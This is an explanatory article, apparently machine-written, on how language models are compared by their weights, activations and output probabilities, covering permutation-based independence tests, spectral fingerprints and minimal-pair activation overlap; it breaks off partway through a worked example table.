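# Comparing language models by their parameters, activations and outputs

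## What it means for two language models to be alike

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. Developers have published thousands of language models. Many are built from other models or trained on overlapping collections of text, and developers do not always document this, so researchers compare the models themselves. Some want to know whether a company has relabelled somebody else's model as its own. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. Others want to predict a model's performance from the models it resembles, or to find out how much of a model depends on chance events in its training.

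Two language models can be alike in different ways, and the methods for comparing them do not all measure the same one. The models may store nearly the same numbers. They may store quite different numbers but respond to a sentence with similar internal patterns. Or they may give a text similar probabilities even though their stored numbers and internal patterns both differ. Knowing roughly what happens inside a model helps explain how two models can be alike in one of these ways but not another.

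### One sentence through a model

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a small separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. One tokenizer may turn the five words into five tokens, while another may split "cabinet" in two and produce six. The small example model in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

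For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. In that small model each vector has 768 numbers, so the lookup table alone holds about 38 million. These are some of the model's parameters, or weights. Training determines the values of the weights, and the developer then stores them in a file. They stay the same whatever text the model receives.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer does two things. An attention step brings information from earlier tokens to each position, so that the vector at "cabinet" can pick up the fact that the subject, "keys", is plural. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

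$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations (some authors call them representations). Unlike the weights, they depend on the text. There are a lot of them, too. Gaperon, an open model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so five tokens produce 5 × 32 × 4,096 = 655,360 numbers, even if one counts only a single vector per token per layer. Attention runs only backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole text. That makes it a natural place to read activations.

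At the end the model turns the last vector into a prediction. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more weight matrix, which yields a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

For the sentence about the keys, a good model might give "are" a probability of 0.5 and "is" a much smaller one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "missing" has probability 0.2 after "are", the continuation "are missing" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A model's next-token probabilities therefore determine the probability of every text it could read or write. The term "output distribution" covers both the next-token probabilities and the probabilities of whole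 texts.

If two models share a tokenizer, they assign next-token probabilities to the same list of tokens, so one can compare their distributions token by token. If their tokenizers differ, the lists don't match, and it is easier to compare the probabilities that the models give to whole texts.

### Where the weights come from

A model starts with random weights. During pre-training, the long first stage of training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token in text from a very large corpus. The Pythia models, a suite from the research group EleutherAI, were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public and mostly English corpus, in 143,000 adjustments, each based on about two million tokens.

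Chance affects at least two parts of training, the starting weights and the order of the text. A number called the seed fixes both, so repeating a run with the same seed and software should give the same result. To see how much the seed matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 more Pythia models, using nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, there are ten models per size with the same architecture, corpus and training settings. The documents in the corpus are the same for every run, but the software shuffles them before packing them into training sequences of equal length, so each run uses sequences that no other run does.

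Post-training follows pre-training and refines the model for particular uses, such as answering questions in a chat. It accounts for a growing part of recent progress, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international assessment of that name. The simplest form is fine-tuning, where the developer keeps adjusting the pre-trained weights on a smaller, more specialised set of texts.

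Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses two versions, neither of which copies weights from teacher to student. With hard labels, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it. With soft labels, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry far more information per token. In the paper's soft-label set-up, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it.

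### Parameters, activations and probability distributions

Two models can thus be compared by their parameters (the stored weights), their activations (the vectors each layer produces from a text) or their output probabilities. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, sort earlier research into these three groups. Under parameters they list a statistical test by Zhu and colleagues of whether two models came from independent training runs. Their example for activations is a study by Zhou and colleagues of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one word or phrase, one grammatical and one not. Zhou and colleagues compare how the activations shift between the two sentences in one model with how they shift in another, and conclude that pre-training data strongly influence the result. Methods in the third group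 give two models the same text and measure how far their probabilities diverge.

A year later, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used a different grouping in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. They grouped weights and activations as "model internals" and split outputs into generated texts and log-likelihood vectors, which list the log-probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of texts. This suits their aim of placing hundreds of models on one map, because internals offer no ready common basis for comparing models of different design, and generated texts vary with random sampling.

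The 2025 division works better for explaining what makes two models alike. Two models can be similar in their weights but not their activations, or the reverse, so merging the two categories loses information. Generated text is a sample from the output distribution, so it seems fair to treat it as a noisier form of the same evidence.

Each kind of comparison needs a different degree of access. Liu and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the examiner has the weights or full details of the model, from grey-box access to limited internal information and black-box access, where the examiner can only send queries. Comparing weights requires white-box access, and comparing activations usually requires white-box or grey-box access. Comparing outputs can require only black-box access. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts both generated texts and output probabilities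 as black-box evidence, but a commercial service may return the texts and withhold the probabilities, which rules out any method that needs the probability of a text chosen in advance. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira study only models with public weights and leave closed models to future work.

Anyone with a model's weights can run it on any text and record its activations and output probabilities, but somebody with only the probabilities cannot in general work out the weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes static methods, which analyse the stored weights, from forward-pass methods, which record internal states while the model processes an input. A static comparison needs no text. Activations and outputs exist only for particular texts, so comparing either depends on the texts chosen, and two models may be close on news articles and far apart on computer code.

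### Four questions in one word

When people call two models alike they may have any of four questions in mind.

One question is whether the models share ancestry, meaning that one model's weights descend from the other's or both descend from a common ancestor. This is a matter of historical fact, so it has a definite answer even when nobody outside the company knows it. It is the question that matters in most disputes over ownership.

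A different question is whether the models compute in the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, treats this as representational similarity, the comparison of activations, and points out that the question has no answer until somebody decides which differences count. The numbering of a model's internal units is arbitrary, so two models whose activations differ only in the order of the entries should presumably count as the same. Many researchers also ignore rotations, because rotation preserves all distances and angles between the vectors for different inputs. Some go further and ignore any invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo it. Critics reply that this makes nearly all sets of activations equivalent once the vectors have more entries than there are inputs to compare.

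Similarity of behavior is easier to define, since outputs have fixed meanings. If two models share a tokenizer, the same output entry stands for "are" in both. A measure that ignores the order of entries would be unsuitable here, because it would treat a model certain of "are" and a model certain of "is" as identical. But similar behavior does not show that two models compute alike. Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations, and that representations which seem similar can still lead to different outputs.

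The last question is whether the models learned from the same data. Like shared ancestry, this concerns the models' history, but either can occur without the other. Separate teams can train on the same corpus without exchanging weights, and models that start from the same weights can be trained on different corpora. Shared data is also the hardest of the four to isolate. Two models may agree because they were trained on the same documents, but also because they share a tokenizer, or because both are capable enough to name the capital of France correctly. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) make a related complaint in *TokenPrint* about family trees built from model outputs. Such a tree groups similar models together but doesn't show how much similarity to expect from a shared ancestor, overlapping data or similar competence.

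### Five pairs to try a measure on

Applying a measure to pairs of models whose relationship is known can show which kind of similarity it detects. The table lists what five such pairs have in common.

| Pair | Ancestry of the weights | Training data | Architecture and tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reordered copy | Same weights in a different order | Same | Same |
| Model and fine-tuned version | One descends from the other | Same pre-training data; one model has seen more | Normally the same |
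| Teacher and distilled student | Separate | Student learns from teacher's outputs; pre-training data may differ | May differ |
| Same-data pair | Separate | Same pre-training corpus | Same between seeds; may differ between developers |
| No documented relation | No known link | Unknown, may overlap | Usually differ |

The reordered copy is artificial, but anyone with the weights can make one. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward step computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. The matrix $W_1$ turns the incoming vector $x$ into a list of hidden units, the function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, and $W_2$ combines the results. Now shuffle the hidden units with a permutation matrix $P$, and shuffle the columns of $W_2$ to match:

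$$(W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{\top} P\,\sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the stored matrices but not the model's output probabilities, apart from rounding. A single layer with 1,000 hidden units allows more than $10^{2567}$ such orderings. The entries of the vectors that pass between layers can also be reordered, if every part of the model that reads or writes them is changed to match. The activations then contain the same numbers in a different order, and the probabilities again do not change.

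Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b. Its training started from the base model's weights, so it carries over the results of pre-training, and continued on further data.

Real cases of distillation are often more complicated than the table suggests. In the simplest case, teacher and student share no weights, and the only certain link between them is that the student learned from the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made several smaller models by training existing ones on the outputs of its large model R1. Wu and colleagues trace one of these students to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. That student is therefore both a fine-tuned version of the Qwen model and a distilled student of R1.

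Two 410-million-parameter PolyPythias with different seeds can serve as the same-data pair, because their training differs only in the starting weights and the order of the data. The pair should not come from the release's side series of "weight-seed" models, which were meant to differ only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that the starting weights of these models are not actually different, and retrained two models to replace them.

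Two seeds of one suite share not only their data but also a tokenizer, an architecture and a training recipe, any of which might make them similar. Comparing models that share the data but differ in some of these other respects helps separate the causes. Cerebras trained models on the Pile with a different tokenizer and recipe, and RWKV-4-Pile was trained on the same corpus but is not a transformer. The DataDecide models, which *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses alongside the PolyPythias, instead keep the architecture and training budget fixed and vary the data across 25 data recipes.

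The last pair, for instance a Gemma model from Google and a model from the French company Mistral, serves as a baseline. Of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 models that Wu and colleagues compare, 418 have no documented relationship. Some of these pairs may still be related, because developers may omit the model they started from, their accounts of the training data are often incomplete, and models that pass for independent may share large parts of their corpora. The baseline therefore probably includes some shared data, and a measure that responds to shared data may score other pairs less far above it than above a truly unrelated pair.

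## Similarity of parameters

One simple way to compare two models by their parameters is to list all of each model's weights in the same fixed order, as vectors $a$ and $b$, and measure how close the vectors are. For Llama-2-7b, each vector has about seven billion entries. The result depends on how each model's internal units are numbered, which is a matter of chance in training.

### Cosine and distance

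Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between matching entries and takes the square root:

$$\|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity measures whether the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). For two unrelated vectors with millions of random entries centred on zero, it is almost exactly 0.

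The distance depends on the lengths of the parameter vectors and the cosine does not, so the two can rank pairs of models differently. Suppose the vectors of a model and its fine-tuned version both have length 10 and a cosine of 0.98. Their distance is $\sqrt{100+100-196}=2$. Two unrelated models whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0 are closer, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, in which some related models were farther apart than some unrelated ones.

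The cosine between two sets of weights is also a poor predictor of how differently the models behave. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added random noise to the token lookup tables of two models. Noise with 0.3 times the typical size of the weights lowered the cosine between the old and new tables to 0.958 in both models, as the formula $1/\sqrt{1+0.3^2}$ predicts. But on a word-prediction test, the perplexity (a measure of error) of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 3.95 to 4.36, while that of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B rose from 9.6 to 24.7.

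Both formulas pair entry $i$ of one vector with entry $i$ of the other, so the vectors need the same number of entries, and each position needs the same role in both models. The formulas therefore cannot compare a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with a one-billion-parameter one. Equal parameter counts are not enough, because one model may have many narrow layers and the other a few wide ones. A change of tokenizer can also mismatch the entries, since row 500 of the lookup table may stand for "are" in one model and "blue" in the other.

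### One function with opposite weights

Matching architectures do not solve the numbering problem. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. The input weights are 1 and −1. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weights are also 1 and −1, so the network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

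The network returns its input. For $x=3$, the hidden units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For $x=-2$, they give 0 and 2, and the output is −2.

Now swap the two hidden units along with their weights. The input weights become −1 and 1, the output weights become −1 and 1, and the function is still $f(x)=x$. But the weight vectors are now $a=(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $b=(-1,1,-1,1)$, so

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{-1-1-1-1}{2\times 2}=-1$$

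The distance between them is 4, the largest possible for two vectors of length 2. By both measures these networks are as different as possible, although they give the same output for every input.

Multiplying the input weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 also leaves the function unchanged, but the cosine with the original drops to about 0.71. Zhang and Goldstein describe a much larger family of such changes in transformers. Many transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, and rotating a vector does not change its length. One can therefore rotate all the vectors that pass between layers and adjust every matrix that takes them as input or produces them, without changing the model's output. One first has to fold the learned scale factors from the rescaling step into the next matrix. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, it takes more than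 eight million independent numbers to specify a rotation.

The obvious repair is to look for the best reordering before comparing. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes this procedure, known as weight matching, for two networks $A$ and $B$ of the same architecture:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P}\ \|A - P[B]\|$$

where $P$ ranges over the allowed reorderings. There is no known efficient way to find the exact optimum in a deep network, so in practice one matches a layer at a time and repeats until nothing improves. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) does this for small classifiers, identifying each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights together. In the example above those signatures are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Matching pairs each unit with its twin, undoes the swap and brings the cosine back to 1.

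However, matching makes even two unrelated networks look a little alike, because it picks the best of the many possible orderings of a wide layer. To interpret a matched score, one has to know how high it would be by chance.

### Testing for independent starting weights

Zhu and colleagues get at chance levels through the random starting weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the weights of the two models are statistically independent:

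$$H_0:\ \theta_1 \perp \theta_2, \qquad \theta_k = A_k(\theta_k^0)$$

Here $\theta_k^0$ stands for the starting weights of model $k$ and $A_k$ for everything that affects them afterwards, including the training data, their order and the optimiser. Only the starting weights are treated as random. A fine-tuned model is not independent of its base, because it starts from the base model's weights. But two models that start from separately drawn random weights count as independent, even if they learn from the same corpus or one is distilled from the other.

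Training thousands of new models would show how similar independent models look, but it would be very expensive. Because of the reordering symmetry, shuffled copies of a trained model can serve as a cheaper substitute. Developers normally draw the starting weights of all hidden units in a layer from the same distribution, so every numbering of the units is equally likely. Common optimisers also treat the units alike whatever their numbers, so reordering the units before training leads to the same trained model as reordering them afterwards. A shuffled copy of a trained model is therefore exactly what some other, equally likely draw of starting weights would have produced. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

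The basic test works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity of model 1 and model 2, for instance by Euclidean distance.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of model 1, together with their weights, and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say 99 times.
4. Find where the original score ranks among all 100.

If the models are independent, the original numbering of model 1's hidden units has no special relation to model 2, so the original is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled copies. If model 2 is a fine-tuned version of model 1, its hidden unit 37 began as unit 37 of model 1 and probably still resembles it. Shuffling destroys that correspondence, so the original ranks above all the copies. The p-value is the probability of a rank at least this high under the null hypothesis, here 1 in 100. This calculation is valid regardless of either model's training data.

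Ranking against shuffled copies also makes Euclidean distance usable again. A shuffled copy has the same length as the original, so the differences in length that distort the raw distance cancel out. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that the procedure in effect standardises the distances.

With 99 copies the p-value cannot go below 0.01. For a sharper test, the authors match each hidden unit of model 1 to a unit of model 2 by the cosine of their incoming weights, one to one, and check whether the matching preserves the numbering. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation,

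$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

where unit $i$ of one model matches unit $\pi(i)$ of the other and $h$ is the number of hidden units. If every unit matches its own number, $r=1$. For independent models the matching is a random shuffle and $r$ is close to 0, with a known distribution that gives a p-value without any simulated copies. Since each layer can have its own numbering, the layers provide independent evidence, and a standard formula (Fisher's method) combines their p-values. A variant of the test matches hidden units by their activations on random tokens instead of their weights.

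These tests were tried on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. In 69 of the pairs, the two models belong to the same family tree, and the tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama-2-7b.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7b | Relation | Distance, 99 copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
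| Original Llama-7b | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Descendant | 0.01 | Below $10^{-307}$ | Below $10^{-307}$ |
| Llemma | Descendant | 0.01 | Below $10^{-307}$ | Below $10^{-307}$ |

The test detects that the two versions of Vicuna have different base models. Llemma is harder to match to Llama 2 because its developers continued training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2, but the units of the two models still correspond. The test also links Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

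### When somebody has shuffled the units

Anyone who wants to hide a copied model can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The outputs stay the same, but the units are no longer numbered as in the original model, so the tests above fail. In what Zhu and colleagues call the constrained setting, the models share an architecture and nobody has tampered with them in this way. In their unconstrained setting, the architectures may differ and someone may have deliberately altered the weights.

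Their solution uses a feature of the feed-forward step in many recent models, which combines two matrices:

$$f(x) = D\,\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big)$$

The "gate" matrix $G$ and the "up" matrix $U$ each produce one number per hidden unit, $\sigma$ acts on each gate number separately, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Anyone who shuffles the rows of $G$ has to shuffle the rows of $U$ in the same way, or the wrong numbers get multiplied. The test therefore matches the units of two models once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs, then checks whether the two matchings agree. They should agree if the models are related, even after a shuffle, but there is no reason for them to agree if the models are independent.

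This version has no proof that its p-values are exact, because nobody can list every change to the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. In practice, though, the values on the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and on all related pairs they were practically zero. They stayed that small even after the authors replaced individual feed-forward layers of Vicuna 1.5 with wider ones, trained from scratch to imitate the originals.

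The test can also compare single layers. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta probably kept. Within the first layer, the 8,192 hidden units that were kept seem to be spread across the original 14,336 rather than taken from one contiguous block.

### Same data, different seeds

Two models trained on the same data from different seeds are independent under the null hypothesis, so shared data alone should not produce low p-values in these tests. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same public corpus, Dolma, with different starting weights and a different data order. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The test that matches units by weights gave p-values of 0.64, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.82, all far from significant.

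The robust test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Only one of the 16 values from the four tests is below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. Still, the robust test's values fall at every step, and 18 billion tokens is a short run for a model of this size. Since the robust test has no exact guarantee, a longer run would be useful.

The exact tests need no further experiment, because the mathematics makes their p-values valid for any training data. Training data may still leave a trace in the weights, but the tests detect only agreement between the numbering of two models. If shared data made the weights similar in a way unrelated to numbering, every shuffled copy would score the same as the original, so all 100 scores would tie and the test would not detect the similarity. Detecting it requires a measure that shuffling does not change.

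### Spectral fingerprints

A weight matrix stretches the vectors it multiplies by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the amounts of stretching along a set of perpendicular directions. Reordering or rotating the matrix's inputs or outputs changes these directions but not the singular values. Several research groups have used the list of singular values, called the "spectrum", as a fingerprint. Zhang and Prasad (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, summarise the spectrum's shape and use the result to trace lineage and cluster similar models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the gate matrices to separate models with a common source from unrelated ones.

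Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ask for finer distinctions. Their method, Trace, reduces each weight matrix $W$ to one number:

$$t(W)=\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top W)}=\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Although $t(W)$ is described in spectral terms, it is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is the length of the matrix written out as a vector. In the two-unit example, $t(W)$ for the input weights is $\sqrt{2}$ both before and after the swap.

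Chen and colleagues compute this number in every layer for seven kinds of matrix, four from the attention step and three from the feed-forward step. This gives each kind a profile that shows where its weights are large or small across the depth of the model. If two models have different numbers of layers, linear interpolation stretches the shorter profile to the length of the longer one. For example, a three-layer profile of (10, 20, 30) becomes (10, 15, 20, 25, 30) when the other model has five layers.

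The method compares the two profiles by Pearson correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall together and ignores their overall level. If the five-layer model has the profile (2, 3, 5, 4, 6), the correlation is 0.9, although the values in this profile are much smaller than those in the other. The final Trace score is the average correlation over the seven kinds of matrix.

One paper sorts pairs of models into three regimes. Independent-origin models come from different developers or training pipelines. Same-series models share an architecture and pipeline and differ mainly in size. Shared-base models descend from the same pre-trained weights.

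| Regime | Pairs | Example | Range of Trace scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | 27 | Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B | 0.03–0.62 | 0.31 |
| Same series | 10 | Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.45–0.93 | 0.65 |
| Shared base | 20 | Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | 0.997–1.000 | Almost 1 |

Shared-base pairs are easy to recognise, and earlier methods recognise them too. The new result is that Trace separates same-series pairs from independent pairs better than earlier methods do. Chen and colleagues measure this separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-series pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent pair, where guessing would give 0.5. They report 0.850 for Trace and, for two earlier methods, 0.655 for PDF and 0.256 for AWM. PDF correlates the standard deviations of the weights from layer to layer, and AWM compares attention matrices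 after matching up the layers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the individual scores that the authors list. Calculating the AUC from those scores for the 27 independent and 10 same-series pairs gives about 0.96 for Trace, 0.67 for PDF and 0.72 for AWM. Trace is still well ahead, but AWM is no longer worse than guessing. The difference may be because the authors also made a noisy copy of every pair, which raised the count from 57 pairs to "over 110".

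Trace's large lead over PDF is a little surprising. When the weights in a matrix average about zero, their standard deviation is proportional to $t(W)$, so the two methods start from nearly the same numbers. The improvement presumably comes from which matrices Trace uses and how it combines them.

Ten same-series pairs are also a small sample, and one of them may not belong in it. AWM gives Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B a score of 0.67, compared with at most 0.08 for the other nine pairs, which suggests that Mixtral inherited some of its weights from the smaller model. Models from different companies can also score higher than models from the same series. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have a Trace score of 0.62, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B have a score of 0.45. Adding random noise to the weights lowered the score of the two Gemma models from 0.62 to 0.03, although the scores of most other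 pairs hardly changed.

### Do similar weights indicate shared data?

Models in the same series have more similar weight profiles than independent models, but this does not justify treating a high Trace score as a sign of shared data. Although models in a series are usually trained on the same or similar data, they also share an architecture and a training recipe, as do two seeds of one suite. Wu and colleagues point out that the Pythia models were even trained on the data in the same order.

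Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company but differ in architecture and pre-training corpus. Across four pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, the Trace score averages 0.48, about midway between the same-series and independent averages. The drop from 0.65 could be due to the new data, the new architecture or both.

Networks can have similar spectra without common ancestry. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) compares ten networks that differ only in their seed and finds nearly equal singular values in the hidden layers. But those networks had the same training data and recipe, so the result fits either explanation.

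There is some evidence that architecture affects weights more than training data does. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 1,200 models and found that within one architecture the weights of a layer vary mostly along a few common directions, largely regardless of the training data. If so, similar weights in two models of the same architecture may have little to do with their training data. Five hundred of the models are adapters for Mistral-7B, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of one pre-trained model. Because they share that base, they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Other collections in the study, such as a set of image networks, were trained from scratch. The study bears only indirectly on Trace, which uses the size of the weights and not the directions in which they vary.

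Chen and colleagues varied the data while holding the architecture and starting weights fixed, though only in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10, 25, 50 and 100% of a set of 52,000 instructions. Trace hardly changed. A more sensitive measure, which compares the main directions of the weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it. But each run made three passes over its data in batches of 128, so the full set produced about 1,200 updates and the smallest about 120. The drop may therefore reflect the amount of training, and the measure doesn't show which text the model was trained on.

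Zhang and Goldstein properly separated the effects of seed and data by training four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two seeds and two corpora. One corpus was general web text and the other was mathematical web pages. The architecture, tokenizer and most training settings were the same for all four models. Any two of the models shared a seed, a corpus or neither.

To compare two models, the authors start from the token lookup tables and compute the rotation $\tilde U$ that best turns one into the other. They then look for the reordering $P$ closest to that rotation and score the fit as $c=\operatorname{tr}(P\tilde U^\top)$. A perfect fit scores $n$, the number of entries in each token's vector. For models with unrelated starting weights, $\tilde U$ should be a random rotation, which gives an approximate bound on the p-value:

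$$p \le n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$ corrects for searching through all possible reorderings. With $n=896$, the bound drops below 1 only when the score exceeds about 102, and then falls very quickly as the score rises. In a separate trial, a Qwen model was given a new tokenizer and an empty lookup table and trained on 12 billion tokens. Its score against the original was 326, for a p-value of about $10^{-20806}$.

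In the four-model experiment, models with the same seed matched clearly even though one was trained on general web text and the other on mathematics. Models with different seeds showed no significant match, even when they were trained on the same corpus.

A model's weights largely keep the orientation set by their random start because of a symmetry. Training changes the weights in whatever direction improves the predictions, and rotating or renumbering the model's internal vectors does not affect the predictions, so training does not push the weights that way. This argument is exact only for idealised optimisers. The popular Adam family does not fully satisfy it for rotations, but Zhang and Goldstein still detected common origins after training on trillions of further tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also finds a seed-specific mark that lasts through training, although the scores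 of related and unrelated models overlap on its basic measure.

The raw weights of two models therefore match when the models share a starting point, and sharing training data does not produce this match. The experiment is small, with four models trained on at most 12 billion tokens each, but the OLMo comparison by Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion at 7 billion parameters.

It is unclear whether training data leave a trace that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Zhang and Goldstein noticed block-like patterns in the attention matrices of models with different seeds, and suggested that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features. The shared architecture could also produce such patterns, so their explanation remains a guess.

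At least in small networks, the weights must contain some trace of the training data. *MLDS* (2021) collects thousands of small networks labelled with their training data, and shows that a classifier can tell from the weights which dataset a network learned from. This is easier than judging a single pair of language models, because a classifier trained on many labelled networks can learn which features of the weights vary with the data. A general similarity score mixes these features with everything else that shapes the weights.

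None of these studies varies the pre-training data of language models while using a measure that does not depend on how the units are numbered. Existing models would allow such a test. One could compute Trace scores between PolyPythias of the same size, which share a corpus but not a seed, and between DataDecide models of the same size trained on different corpora. If changing the corpus lowers the score more than changing the seed does, the similarity of the weights partly reflects shared data. If both kinds of pair have about equally high scores, the similarity within a series probably comes from the architecture and the training recipe.

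## Similarity of activation differences on minimal pairs

Activations have the same numbering problem as weights, and some models have more numbers per activation than others. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* by never directly comparing activations from different models. Within each model, they find which grammatical errors shift the activations in similar ways. Then they check whether the groupings match between two models.

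### From activations to neighbour overlap

The method starts from minimal pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and the ungrammatical "The cats annoys Tim". Write $x^+$ for the grammatical sentence and $x^-$ for the ungrammatical one, and let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the activations they produce in one model. The activation difference is

$$\Delta z = z^+ - z^-$$

Both sentences are about cats and Tim, so subtracting their activations should remove this shared content and leave the effect of the error.

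Next comes a cosine between the activation differences of two minimal pairs $i$ and $j$, still within the same model:

$$s_{ij} = \cos(\Delta z_i, \Delta z_j)$$

Zhou and colleagues call this number "linguistic similarity". It is close to 1 when the two errors move the model's activations in nearly the same direction.

Only the last step involves a second model. For each minimal pair $i$, one lists the $k$ other pairs with the highest cosines in model $A$, makes the same kind of list for model $B$, and counts the entries that appear on both. With $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ for the two lists and $n$ for the number of minimal pairs, the neighbour overlap is

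$$O_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

The measure is 1 if the two models produce the same list for every pair, and 0 if their lists for a pair never share an entry. Researchers also call it mutual k-nearest neighbours.

The method takes cosines between activation differences only within each model. A cosine between two models' activation differences would often be undefined, because activations differ in size: those of Pythia-14m have 128 numbers and those of GPT-NeoX-20B have 6,144. Only a list of sentence pairs is carried from one model to the other. Reordering or rotating a model's activations can defeat a direct comparison of weights, but it changes none of the model's cosines, so a model and its reordered copy have an overlap of exactly 1.

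### A worked example

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers in model $A$ and three in model $B$. If, in model $A$, "The cats annoy Tim" gives (5, 2) and "The cats annoys Tim" gives (4, 2), the activation difference is (1, 0). The table lists invented differences for four minimal pairs, with the nearest neighbour of each ($k=1$).

| Minimal pair | Difference in A | Nearest in A | Difference in B | Nearest in B |
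|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cats annoy/annoys Tim | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
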